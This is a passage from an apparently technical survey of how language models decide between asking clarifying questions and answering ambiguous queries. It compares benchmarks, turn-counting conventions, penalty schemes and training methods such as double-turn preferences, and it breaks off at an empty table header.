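The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, which adds a written description of each interpretation to 2,000 AmbigQA questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated the user and graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in two versions of the test. The first ends with the assistant's answer, and the second lets the user correct it. The two methods with a word limit allowed 100 words for the assistant's messages and 50 for the user's.

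| Method | Questions, answer final | Score, answer final | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Score, user can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Reason in writing, then ask or answer | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| Maximise the fall in entropy, less costs | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
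| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |

With this model, REVOIR's advantage is that it asks fewer questions, since prompting the model to reason gave slightly higher scores. When the user could correct it, REVOIR asked half as many questions, as it should according to the calculation above, while the other interactive methods asked more. The scores also have little room to rise, since an assistant that paraphrased the reference answer got only 0.619. Quadrupling REVOIR's word limits increased its questions from 1.9 to 5.6 but its score only from 0.537 to 0.553. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4 mini, however, REVOIR outscored the reasoning prompt when the first answer was final.

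REVOIR saves the user effort but takes more computation, using about four times as much text per conversation as the reasoning prompt. The test may also overstate the need for corrections, because its simulated user was strict. When people read 18 conversations in which the simulated user had rejected the final answer, they found the answer satisfactory in 10.

In the ADAPT test, an agent cooks meals for a user with unstated preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences when its prompt included example users, about six points more than an agent that always asked. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Asking more questions doesn't reliably improve results, since an agent also has to use the replies well.

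Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite outscored all the interactive methods on CondAmbigQA by answering directly with some reasoning. When asked who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street, it listed actors from the 1947, 1955, 1959, 1973 and 1994 versions. The judge didn't penalise length, so a list that contained the intended answer could score well. Listing is a third option that the calculation leaves out. It is often best when there are few interpretations and each answer is a name, but it would be a poor way to handle a travel-plan request with five possible meanings.

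### Ambiguity that depends on the model

The condition for asking changes if a model is more accurate on some interpretations than others. Let *k*′ be the chance that it answers correctly on an interpretation it would not have guessed. The gain from asking is then *k*′*q*(1 − *p*), because asking changes the answer only when the model would have guessed the wrong interpretation. The gain does not depend on the model's accuracy on the interpretation it would have guessed.

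Tang and colleagues build on a similar idea by distinguishing world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a particular model can give. For example, "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The question is ambiguous for a model that can give both answers. A model that can give only Holloway has a *k*′ of zero, and the reply to a clarifying question can't help it find the other answer.

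Models often know only some of the answers to an ambiguous question. In Su and Cardie's experiment, GPT-4.1 could answer every rewritten version of only 21.4% of the ambiguous questions. Tang and colleagues found that larger models tend to know more of the answers, though even the best fell well short of knowing them all. Stronger models should therefore have reason to ask for clarification on more questions.

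To count the answers a model knows, the researchers devised a method called CircleClar:

1. The model lists all the plausible answers to the question, six times over, and the method merges the lists.
2. For each answer, the model writes an unambiguous version of the question that should lead to it.
3. The model answers that version ten times. The method keeps the original answer if at least six of the ten attempts return to it.

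If no answer remains, the model should abstain. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if several remain, it should ask a clarifying question.

The researchers tested this rule on AmbigQA and on 100 questions they had checked and corrected by hand, using four models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Using the rule to choose between the three actions worked better overall than prompting the model to choose directly. Explaining the rule in the prompt brought little consistent improvement. In most cases, Baan and colleagues' method, Belief-Augmented Generation, was close to a policy of always taking the same action. Most of the older methods for detecting ambiguity, which include Intent-Sim, were also close to chance at recognising questions to which the model knew several answers.

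However, the comparison favours CircleClar, because Tang and colleagues determined the correct action with a similar procedure. They had each model answer the annotators' rewritten questions ten times and counted the answers it gave reliably. The other methods were designed for different targets. CircleClar's advantage is also smaller with stronger models. On the corrected questions, its lists of answers scored 74.1 out of 100 for GPT-5.4 mini, against 59.4 for asking the model once to list every plausible answer. For GPT-5.5, the scores were 68.9 and 68.5.

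The rule also undervalues asking when the model can answer one interpretation but not another. Suppose a model has heard of both Jungle Book films but knows who voiced the snake only in the 1967 one. If it asks and learns that the user means the 2016 film, it can admit that it doesn't know, which is better than naming Holloway. It could also reply without asking that Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film, so the user can see which version the answer covers. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out interpretations a model can recognise but not answer.

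Their corrections to AmbigQA also suggest that low rates of asking may be less of a fault than they appear. They rejected some questions labelled ambiguous, such as one about the latest version of the iPhone's software, because the listed alternatives are about earlier years. A model is right to answer such a question without asking, but in Su and Cardie's data this would count as a missed ambiguity.

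### What the prompt invites

Su and Cardie's models were told to answer the question directly, which partly explains why they rarely asked for clarification. Models can ask much more often when the prompt offers asking as an option. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test, which also used questions from AmbigQA, Llama 3.1 8B asked an average of 3.8 clarifying questions per conversation with the reasoning prompt. No model was tested in both studies, but the difference is far too large for the choice of model alone to explain.

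A low rate of clarifying questions under a neutral prompt therefore measures what a model does by default. To test whether it is unable to tell when clarification is needed, an experimenter has to invite clarifying questions and check whether the model asks them when the user's question is ambiguous. Baan and colleagues did this, and their models asked for clarification much more often, but barely more often on ambiguous questions than on others. The same model can both rarely ask by default and be unable to tell when it should.

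A weak invitation may not be enough to make a model ask. Su and Cardie also report accuracy for runs with a setting called "refuse if ambiguous", which the paper doesn't explain further. GPT-4o scored 53.6% on ambiguous questions with the setting and 53.4% without it. If the setting told the model to decline ambiguous questions, GPT-4o must rarely have done so, even though it called 80% of them ambiguous when asked to judge them.

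More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and they saw similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve the answer rather than to consider whether they need more information. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards useful-looking answers more than admissions of uncertainty, a plausible explanation that they didn't test. Other researchers have tried rewarding a clarifying question for the answers it eventually leads to.

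### OpenAI's rules on asking

Developers also decide how often they want their models to ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells them to weigh "the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user". In the version of October 2025, the usual default is to attempt an answer and mention what information would improve it. Four of the examples show where OpenAI draws the line:

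| Request | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, say so, and invite a correction |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which team, or give a comprehensive answer, unless the context shows which team the user follows |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
| Translating code from Python to JavaScript, with only code as output | Translate it without asking where the code will run |

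It counts as a violation if a model asks "New York or Minnesota?" about Rochester, or if it assumes without any context that "the Giants" means the San Francisco Giants. Guessing in the first case and asking in the second fits the condition for asking. One Rochester is presumably the likelier meaning, and the user can easily correct a wrong guess. "The Giants" could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan, and a wrong guess would give the user a full roster for the wrong team.

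A model that followed these rules perfectly could ask very rarely on AmbigQA. For the Gimme Shelter question, it could name both singers and say which performance each belongs to. For a question with one dominant interpretation, it could state its assumption. Su and Cardie's judge would record most such replies as answers, because under its instructions a reply counts as asking only if it contains an explicit question or request. A fair test of these rules would also have to score stated assumptions and labelled lists of answers.

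OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Spec as a target that the company's models do not yet fully meet, so a model may not follow its advice on clarifying questions. That advice is also a default that context can override, so a developer can instruct a model to ask more questions or none.

OpenAI expects models that act as agents to fill in missing details themselves while limiting side effects, so a search agent is expected to make some guesses. The *Model Spec* makes an exception for mistakes that are serious or hard to undo, such as sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse. Under the condition that includes harm, with the earlier values of *k*, *q* and *c*, even a model that is 99% sure of the recipient should ask if a mistake would do more than about 15 times as much harm as a correct message does good.

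## Counting turns and charging for them

The condition for asking compares the expected gain from a question with its cost, *c*. A test that charges models for their questions needs a value for *c*, and setting one requires first deciding what to count. Most papers report an average number of turns, but they don't all define it the same way.

Baan and colleagues count every message. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, also count every message, but their conversations end with an extra one in which the simulated user states the final answer. Dutta and colleagues count the assistant's messages. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, and Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, count only the clarifying exchanges before the answer. The table applies each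 convention to the Gimme Shelter question.

| Convention | Assistant names a singer at once | Assistant asks "record or tour?", then names a singer |
|---|---|---|
| Baan and colleagues | 2 | 4 |
| Berant and colleagues | 3 | 5 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 1 | 2 |
| Jian and colleagues | 0 | 1 |
| Ta and colleagues | 0 | 1 |

An average of 1.2 turns therefore means slightly more than one question per conversation for Ta and colleagues, but at most one question in every five conversations for Dutta and colleagues. It could even mean no questions in the latter case, because Dutta and colleagues' simulated user corrects wrong answers. A wrong guess followed by a correction and a right answer takes two turns, the same as asking first.

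Even under a fixed counting convention, a model with a low count can give wrong answers, as Zephyr did in IQA-EVAL. In the test by Ta and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT 4.1 asked 1.20 questions per conversation and found the intended interpretation 79.3% of the time. K2-V2, an open model, asked about one question per 500 conversations and found it 39.1% of the time. In Dutta and colleagues' test on AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 was nearly twice as accurate as Phi-4, though they took similar numbers of turns (1.90 and 2.03).

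### What a second question adds

Jian and colleagues measured how much each additional clarifying question helps. They built ClearVQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions about images, by making clear questions vague or misspelling a word, as in "Why would we suspect that these beers are male and female?", which is about a picture of bears. They trained LLaVA, an open model that accepts images, to ask before answering, and GPT-4 played a user who could reply only yes or no. With up to three clarifying questions, the larger of two trained models scored 37.9 out of 100, compared with 31.6 when it answered directly. The first clarifying question raised the score most, the second and third raised it less, and further ones didn't raise it.

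The yes-or-no format explains part of this. Each question is a guess at what the user means, and Jian and colleagues found that the models seldom made a truly new guess after a "no".

Returns would diminish even if every question were as good as the first, because a later question helps only when the earlier ones have failed. With *p* (the first guess is right), *q* (a question reveals the meaning) and *k* (the model then knows the answer) as before, the *n*th question is worth

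*k*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If *k* is 0.7, *p* is 1/3 and *q* is 0.9, the first question is worth 0.42 and the second only 0.04, so with a penalty of 0.1 per question the model should stop after one. If *q* is 0.4 instead, the first three questions are worth 0.19, 0.11 and 0.07, so the model should stop after two.

Web searches are closer to the case with the lower *q*. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed details such as dates and places from 518 queries based on real searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Seven models each had to ask one, two or three questions before a search agent started work. The simulated user replied "unknown" whenever the full query didn't contain the answer, which happened with 60% to 70% of single questions. The score is the percentage of reference facts, weighted by importance, that the search recovered.

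| | No questions | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven models | 19.4 | 24.3 | 26.4 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.4 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 19.4 | 23.5 | 26.4 | 28.3 |

On average, the first question added 4.9 points, the second 2.1 and the third 0.5. GPT-5.2 led with one or two questions, but Baidu's own ERNIE led with three.

Huang and colleagues think extra questions help mainly by making at least one informative reply more likely. That fits the averages but not the change in which model scored highest. With three questions, GPT-5.2 got 1.25 informative replies per conversation and ERNIE got 0.85, yet ERNIE scored two points higher. ERNIE also played the user, rewrote the query and judged the result for every model, which may have helped its own score. Huang and colleagues tried other judges only on one-question conversations.

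*q* probably also falls with each question. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as models asked more questions, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of the questions.

### How RegretBench scores a conversation

Ta and colleagues combine accuracy and effort in one score. Their test, RegretBench, has 6,287 factual questions and 377 shopping requests. They kept questions like "What did Bernoulli discover?", where the name could refer to several scientists, and dropped ones with a dominant meaning, such as what Neymar is known for. The intended interpretation is still chosen at random, as in tests built on AmbigQA, but it is less likely to be one that hardly anybody would mean.

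Behind each question is a hidden list of interpretations and of the features that separate them. For the Gimme Shelter question, the list would contain the recording and the tour, and the only feature would be the kind of performance. A conversation goes as follows:

1. The software picks an interpretation at random and shows the assistant only the original question.
2. The assistant either answers or asks a question in its own words.
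3. The software matches the question to a feature. "Is this about the record or a concert?" matches the kind of performance. "Do you like the Rolling Stones?" matches nothing, so it counts as unsupported.
4. If the question matches, the simulated user, played by GPT-5 Nano, replies with the relevant detail, such as "on tour", and the software updates the probability of each interpretation. An unsupported question changes nothing.
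5. The conversation ends when the assistant answers. After five questions, it has to.

The matching step lets models word their questions freely and still be compared. But Ta and colleagues acknowledge that the software may mark a useful question as unsupported, and the assistant is then penalized for the software's mistake.

The score for a conversation is

reward = success − token cost − penalties.

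Success is 1 if the final answer fits the hidden interpretation and 0 if it doesn't. The token penalty is a fixed amount for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the assistant writes. The assistant also incurs penalties for asking unsupported questions, asking again once the meaning is clear, and failing to answer in time. An uncertain, off-topic or contradictory reply from the user also incurs a penalty, though it may not be the assistant's fault.

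### Equal success, unequal reward

GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, show how much the charges matter. Both faced the same cooperative simulated user.

| | Success | Questions | Token cost | Penalties | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 0.7930 | 1.20 | 0.1134 | 0.0211 | 0.658 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.7952 | 2.14 | 0.2193 | 0.1373 | 0.439 |

Scout's success rate is a fifth of a percentage point higher than GPT 4.1's, but its reward is 0.22 lower. Its extra tokens account for 0.106 of the reward gap and its extra penalties for 0.116. Scout asks more questions than GPT 4.1, and its penalties per question are more than three times as high, which suggests that a larger share of its questions miss the point.

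Ta and colleagues then compare each model with a reference planner, a program that chooses which features to ask about. The planner knows the list of interpretations and features but not which interpretation is the intended one. The comparison gives two further measures:

regret = planner's reward − model's reward

normalized regret = regret ÷ (planner's reward − reward of the best immediate answer).

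A normalized regret of 0 means that the model did as well as the planner. A value of 1 means it did only as well as the best policy of answering immediately, and a value above 1 means it did worse. The software calculates this for each question, which adjusts for differences in how much asking can gain.

GPT 4.1 has a regret of 0.337 and a normalized regret of 0.58, compared with 0.557 and 0.97 for Scout. Scout found the right interpretation four times in five, but after the penalties for turns, its score was hardly better than if it had guessed without asking.

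Plain regret adds little information beyond the reward, since ranking models by either gives nearly the same order. For 15 of the 16 entries in the main results, reward and regret add up to between 0.995 and 0.998, so the planner must be earning close to the maximum reward of 1. It almost always finds the interpretation and loses almost no reward in doing so, presumably because it picks features from a list instead of writing sentences. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model with the lowest token cost, lost 0.099 for 1.06 questions. A model that has to write its questions therefore can't get its regret close to zero at these token prices.

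### Figures that don't add up

Five of the 16 rewards fail a check by subtraction. The printed penalties for GPT 5.4 Nano (0.7607) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super (0.5263) are almost certainly ten times too large, because moving the decimal point makes the subtraction work for both. The other three errors have no such simple explanation. The result is off by 0.08 for K2-Think V2, by 0.04 for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, and by 0.21 for K2-V2, whose reward and regret also don't add up to the usual total.

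K2-Think V2 comes last by a wide margin whichever figure is wrong. Its success rate is 74.5%, but its reward is −4.24 because its token cost is 4.58. That is 40 times GPT 4.1's token cost for only 3.4 times as many questions, probably because the test counted K2-Think's written reasoning. The test doesn't seem to have counted reasoning for every model, since Qwen 3.5 Flash had a slightly lower token cost with reasoning on than off. If so, K2-Think's reward reflects how the test counted tokens more than how many questions a user would have had to answer.

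### Less cooperative users and shoppers

Ta and colleagues also tested two models with a vague user, who gives partial or hesitant replies, and a contradictory one, who sometimes gives conflicting information.

| Model | User | Success | Questions | Reward | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Cooperative | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.566 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Vague | 67.1% | 1.98 | 0.433 | 0.96 |
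| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Contradictory | 67.1% | 2.33 | 0.400 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Cooperative | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.565 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Vague | 77.4% | 2.03 | 0.529 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Contradictory | 76.9% | 2.47 | 0.490 | 0.85 |

The two models tie with the cooperative user, so a ranking based on that user alone would miss Maverick's lead of about 0.09 with each of the other two. Qwen asks the contradictory user more than twice as many questions as the cooperative one, yet it finds the intended interpretation less often and scores no better than if it had guessed. Maverick keeps its success rate almost unchanged by asking more questions, so most of its lost reward comes from the token penalty.

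The models' ranking also depends on the kind of task. Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher than Qwen and Maverick on the factual questions. On the shopping requests, where the assistant has to work out which product the user wants, Grok asked 2.87 questions per conversation and scored −0.06, while Qwen scored 0.43 and Maverick scored 0.47.

Changing the prompt can also raise the reward without improving the answers. When Ta and colleagues showed Qwen one example of a good clarifying conversation, its success rate fell from 71.1% to 69.3%, but its reward rose from 0.566 to 0.571 because it asked fewer questions and incurred fewer penalties. Short advice on when to ask raised both, success to 71.5% and reward to 0.586.

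### Wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions

Dutta and colleagues don't combine everything in one score. They count three kinds of error that could annoy a user:

- An incorrect assumption is a preference that the user has to supply without being asked, because the assistant's answer went against it. If the user means the tour and the assistant says "Merry Clayton", that is one incorrect assumption.
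- A repeated question is about something that the assistant has already asked or the user has already settled.
- An irrelevant question is about something that has no bearing on what the user wants, such as a favourite album.

An irrelevant question counts for less early in the conversation, when the assistant has little to go on. If a question has *I* interpretations and the user has *m* preferences, of which *r* are already settled, each irrelevant question counts as

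1 ÷ *I*^(1 − *r*/*m*).

When there are two singers and one preference, asking about albums counts as half an error before the user mentions the tour and a full error afterwards.

GPT-5.4 was tested on AmbigQA with several strategies. The default instructions didn't mention ambiguity. Another version required the model to clarify every ambiguity and never assume anything. A third strategy, Intent-Sim, asks a clarifying question when simulated replies differ enough, and another prompt makes the model first consider whether it needs a follow-up question. The last column shows the share of conversations with none of the three errors.

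| Strategy | Accuracy | Turns | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Free of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Consider a follow-up first | 65.7% | 1.96 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 30.3% |
| Intent-Sim | 62.0% | 1.85 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 29.6% |
| Optimized prompt | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |
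| Always clarify | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |

The instruction to clarify removed about two thirds of the incorrect assumptions but added 4.3 turns for each one avoided. In many of those turns, the model asked about points the user had already settled, either by splitting them into ever finer ones or by asking "is this what you mean?" after it had interpreted the request correctly. On requests for charts, where the data table limits what could be unclear, the same instruction added only about half a turn, and accuracy was slightly higher than with any other strategy.

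To write the optimized prompt, Dutta and colleagues collected 600 conversations from their three datasets, half with the default prompt and half with the instruction to clarify. They gave these conversations and the error counts to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, which looked for recurring mistakes and revised the prompt. They repeated the process with the conversations in reverse order and kept only the instructions that appeared in both results. The final prompt has eight rules, which include asking about all the open points in one message, treating each reply as final, following well-established conventions without asking, and not silently assuming the most famous interpretation.

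This prompt added only about 1.5 turns for each incorrect assumption it avoided. Dutta and colleagues call the result Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well on all three errors and better on one. That standard is easy to meet, since the default, Intent-Sim and even the instruction to clarify also meet it on AmbigQA. The total number of errors per conversation hardly changed (0.94, against 0.95 by default). But the share of conversations without any error rose by nearly eight points, which is better evidence for the prompt, so the remaining errors were concentrated in fewer conversations. Some of that gain may come from the prompt's opening statement that the user's questions are ambiguous, which the default didn't include.

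### Why accuracy barely moves

By default, GPT-5.4 made almost three times as many incorrect assumptions as when it had to clarify, yet it was slightly more accurate. The simulated user corrects wrong answers for up to ten turns, so a bad guess usually lengthens the conversation without making the final answer wrong.

Accuracy is limited by whether the model knows the answer once it has the right interpretation. Dutta and colleagues describe this as a ceiling that each model reaches whichever strategy it uses. Instructing GPT-5.4 to clarify still lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points, perhaps because some conversations ran out of turns before it answered correctly.

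The default would do much worse in a test where the first answer is final. Only 31.8% of the default conversations had no errors, and repeated and irrelevant questions were too rare to explain most of the rest. At least half of the conversations must therefore have included an incorrect assumption, so GPT-5.4's accuracy on first answers could not have been much above 50%.

### Who should set the price

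RegretBench uses one token price for every model and every user. The next table shows some of its rewards recalculated at other prices, with the conversations and penalties unchanged. It uses only rows whose figures add up.

| Model | Tokens free | Half price | Actual price | Double price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.798 | 0.728 | 0.659 | 0.519 |
| GPT 4.1 | 0.772 | 0.715 | 0.658 | 0.545 |
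| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 0.727 | 0.676 | 0.624 | 0.521 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.703 | 0.634 | 0.565 | 0.426 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, reasoning on | 0.679 | 0.622 | 0.566 | 0.452 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.658 | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.219 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 4.1 happen to tie at the turn penalty Ta and colleagues chose. At half that penalty Gemini wins, and at double it GPT 4.1 wins and Gemini falls just behind DeepSeek. Maverick and Qwen also swap places at almost exactly the chosen penalty. Each model's behaviour is the same in every column, so which model clarifies best depends on the value assigned to a user's time. Scout ranks last among these six whatever the penalty.

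The unit of the penalty also affects which assistants score well. A penalty per turn favours an assistant that puts three questions in one message, a format recommended in Dutta and colleagues' optimized prompt. A penalty per token penalizes that message about as much as three short ones. The per-turn penalty might suit someone who dislikes waiting for replies, while the per-token penalty might suit someone listening to the assistant while driving.

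Berant and colleagues avoid choosing a single price by giving it to the model as part of the prompt. Their reward is

accuracy − α × clarifying questions − β × words in the final answer,

where accuracy is word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 100. In their experiments, α was 0, 2 or 20 and β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5. The assistant could answer, list several answers or ask one question first. When it listed answers, the simulated user picked out the one that fitted its interpretation.

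On the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 14.3 for accuracy when it always answered directly and 16.3 when it always asked first. But its average reward fell from 1.3 to −9.6, because asking added average penalties of 7.3 points for the question and about 5.5 for longer answers. On these averages, asking raises the reward only when questions carry no penalty and the penalty per word is at its lowest, 0.1 points. Even at that word penalty, deducting 2 points per question would cancel the gain. Always listing answers was far worse, with a reward of −46.5, because the lists were long. On unambiguous questions, always asking lowered accuracy by 3.7 points before any penalty.

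Before training, Gemma did not adapt its behaviour to suit the penalties. On AmbigQA, it asked more often as the penalty for questions rose, and when it was told to reason about the reward first, the penalty had no effect on how often it asked. Berant and colleagues then trained it on its own conversations. For each combination of penalties, they found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward and fine-tuned the model on the best examples of that sequence, in three rounds. The trained model asked less as α rose and listed fewer answers as β rose, including at penalties it had not seen in training. Its reward on ambiguous questions was 6.6 and its accuracy 19.9, both higher than with any fixed policy. Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024, so larger models may need less training to adjust to the penalties.

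Someone still has to choose α and β. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring them from a user's preferences or feedback, though they haven't tried it. Experiments with people suggest that the right values vary between requests, and that a question is worth more when the alternative is a long list. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people how they would respond to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" When the customer's taste was uncertain, people tended to list all the drinks if the bar had only four, but were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if it had eight.

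In a second experiment, 118 people read instructions with one, two or three possible meanings and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to act or to ask. They rated asking 4.5 points higher when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, than when it would be minor, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet. A second possible meaning raised the rating by 19.9 points, and a third made no further difference. Tsvilodub and colleagues explain such choices by expected regret, which in their model is what a person stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. RegretBench uses "regret" differently, to compare a finished conversation with a planner's.

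If people adjust the penalty for asking a question to the situation, a benchmark can't set one that suits every use. Ta and colleagues accept that high-stakes uses may call for extra confirmation, which would lower the score under their reward. The party that deploys an assistant, or better still its user, can set the penalty better than the tester can. Testers can report success, questions, tokens and penalties separately, so that a hospital and a quiz app's developer can each rank models by their own priorities from the same conversations.

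## Separating a good question from a good answer

Testers who report success and the number of questions separately still can't tell whether the questions produced the success. An assistant may end with the right answer because it asked a good question, made good use of a vague reply, already knew what most people mean, or was lucky.

By the earlier calculation of when asking is worthwhile, an assistant that asks one question is right with probability *k*(*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*). Suppose there are three equally likely interpretations, so *p* is 1/3. One assistant's questions reveal the meaning 90% of the time, but it knows only 60% of the answers. Another knows 93% of the answers, but its questions reveal the meaning only 40% of the time. Both score 56%. A third of the second assistant's correct answers depend on lucky guesses about the meaning, compared with almost none of the first's. A developer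 should give the first assistant more knowledge and teach the second to ask better questions, but can't tell this from the final score alone.

### Rating the question by itself

The simplest remedy is to have a judge rate the clarifying question. In *AGENT-CQ*, Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this for web searches, comparing questions written by people, by GPT-4 prompted in three different ways, and by Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o rated each question from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including clarity, relevance to the topic and usefulness. It rated them as a strict, a typical and a lenient judge, and the researchers averaged the scores.

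Usefulness is the hardest of these qualities to assess. "Do you mean the song by the Rolling Stones?" is clear, natural and on topic, but it resolves nothing if users with different intentions would all answer yes. A judge has to imagine those users to notice the problem.

To check the judges, 30 crowd workers ranked 1,000 questions in groups of five, one from each source. The workers and the averaged judges both ranked GPT-4 with varying amounts of randomness as the best source and people as the worst. The personas disagreed about the order in between, and the strict one put a different GPT-4 prompt first. Two random rankings of five sources would agree on both the best and the worst one time in 20, so this result is modest support for the judges and only weak evidence about their verdict on any single question.

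The paper also reports how often the judges agreed with people, but for simulated users' replies rather than clarifying questions. Judges and people agreed in 75% of comparisons for overall quality, 73% for relevance, 68% for usefulness and only 53% for naturalness. The people agreed with one another about naturalness 89% of the time, so the judges seem to have applied a different standard for it.

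Siro and colleagues then tested whether better-rated questions improved the search, and found that much higher ratings brought little or no improvement. On the ten-point scale, the questions GPT-4 generated with varied randomness scored 3.8 points higher for usefulness than those it generated from a plain prompt. But the share of searches with a relevant first result rose by only 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points with three search methods, and fell by 4.9 with a fourth.

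If the possible interpretations are known, information gain can replace the rating. It is the entropy before the reply minus the average entropy after it. With two equally likely singers, "record or live?" gains 0.69, all of the initial entropy, while the question about the Rolling Stones gains nothing. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues) proposes two versions of this measure for open-ended questions without a fixed list of candidates. Information gain has a flaw too, because a reply can reduce uncertainty about the meaning without changing the answer, as with the writer and producer of "Total Eclipse of the Heart".

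### Rating the question by the answers it leads to

Zhang and colleagues judge a clarifying question by what happens after the user replies. They use the results to train models, as follows:

1. A model writes six clarifying questions about the user's question.
2. For each recorded answer, a simulated user who wants that answer replies to each clarifying question.
3. A separate model gives each user a final answer.
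4. The method prefers the clarifying question that gets the largest share of users the answer they want. If a direct answer does equally well, the method prefers the direct answer.

Zhang and colleagues call the results double-turn preferences. Developers usually collect single-turn preferences, for which annotators compare the assistant's possible replies without seeing what would follow. Suppose one annotator means the record and another means the tour. If they see only the first reply, "Merry Clayton" satisfies one of them, while "record or tour?" gives neither an answer, so the guess wins. If they can reply and see the final answers, the question can satisfy both. Zhang and colleagues suspect single-turn preferences are one reason chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions, although they didn't test this on any developer's own training data.

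Three small models were trained to ask clarifying questions, then trained further with one kind of preference or the other. The single-turn preferences came from Starling, a model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The same separate model gave the final answers in both cases, so differences in the score reflect the questions. The table shows answer-set F1 on AmbigQA's test questions.

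| Method | Assistant's turns | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, no preference training | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, single-turn preferences | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, double-turn preferences | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Ask or answer, double-turn preferences | 1.56–1.61 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

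Double-turn preferences beat single-turn ones by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Every candidate in that comparison was a clarifying question, so the result shows that single-turn preferences are poor at picking the best question, but it doesn't support the more interesting claim that they discourage asking.

The models that could choose between asking and answering lost most of the gain. When Llama 2 chose which questions to ask about, it scored only 0.9 points more than the 23.4 that random choices would have scored.

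The gains on unambiguous questions are suspiciously large, because a clarifying question can't help by revealing which interpretation the user means when there is only one. Always asking with double-turn preferences raised F1 over answering directly by 12 to 15 points on questions with one recorded answer and by 11 to 13 on ambiguous ones. Its advantage over single-turn preferences was about 7 points on unambiguous questions and only 2.5 to 5 on ambiguous ones.

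The simulated user probably explains this, because it receives the answer, whereas Baan and colleagues' simulated user receives a rewritten question. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can give a strong hint without stating it. If the assistant asks whether the singer was American or British, a user who has the name can say "American", but someone who wanted to know who sang might not be able to answer. The training may therefore have partly taught models to ask questions that draw out hints. Zhang and colleagues interpret the same gains more favourably, as a sign that clarifying questions can help a model find answers in general.

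### Measuring the information recovered

Another approach is to remove a known piece of information and see how much of it a question brings back. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, built a test called HotpotQA-FLM from questions that require combining several facts. They delete one necessary fact and let the model being tested ask one question. A small replying model then picks the most fitting fact from about 40, and another small model uses it to answer the original question. The score is

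recovery = 100 × (F1 with the reply − F1 without it) ÷ (F1 with all the facts − F1 without the reply).

On the 400 questions for which one of the researchers also wrote clarifying questions, F1 was 53.0 without the deleted fact and 71.7 with all the facts. GPT-4o's clarifying questions raised F1 from 53.0 to 61.6, which is 46% of the difference.

| Who asks | Replies with the deleted fact | Recovery |
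|---|---|---|
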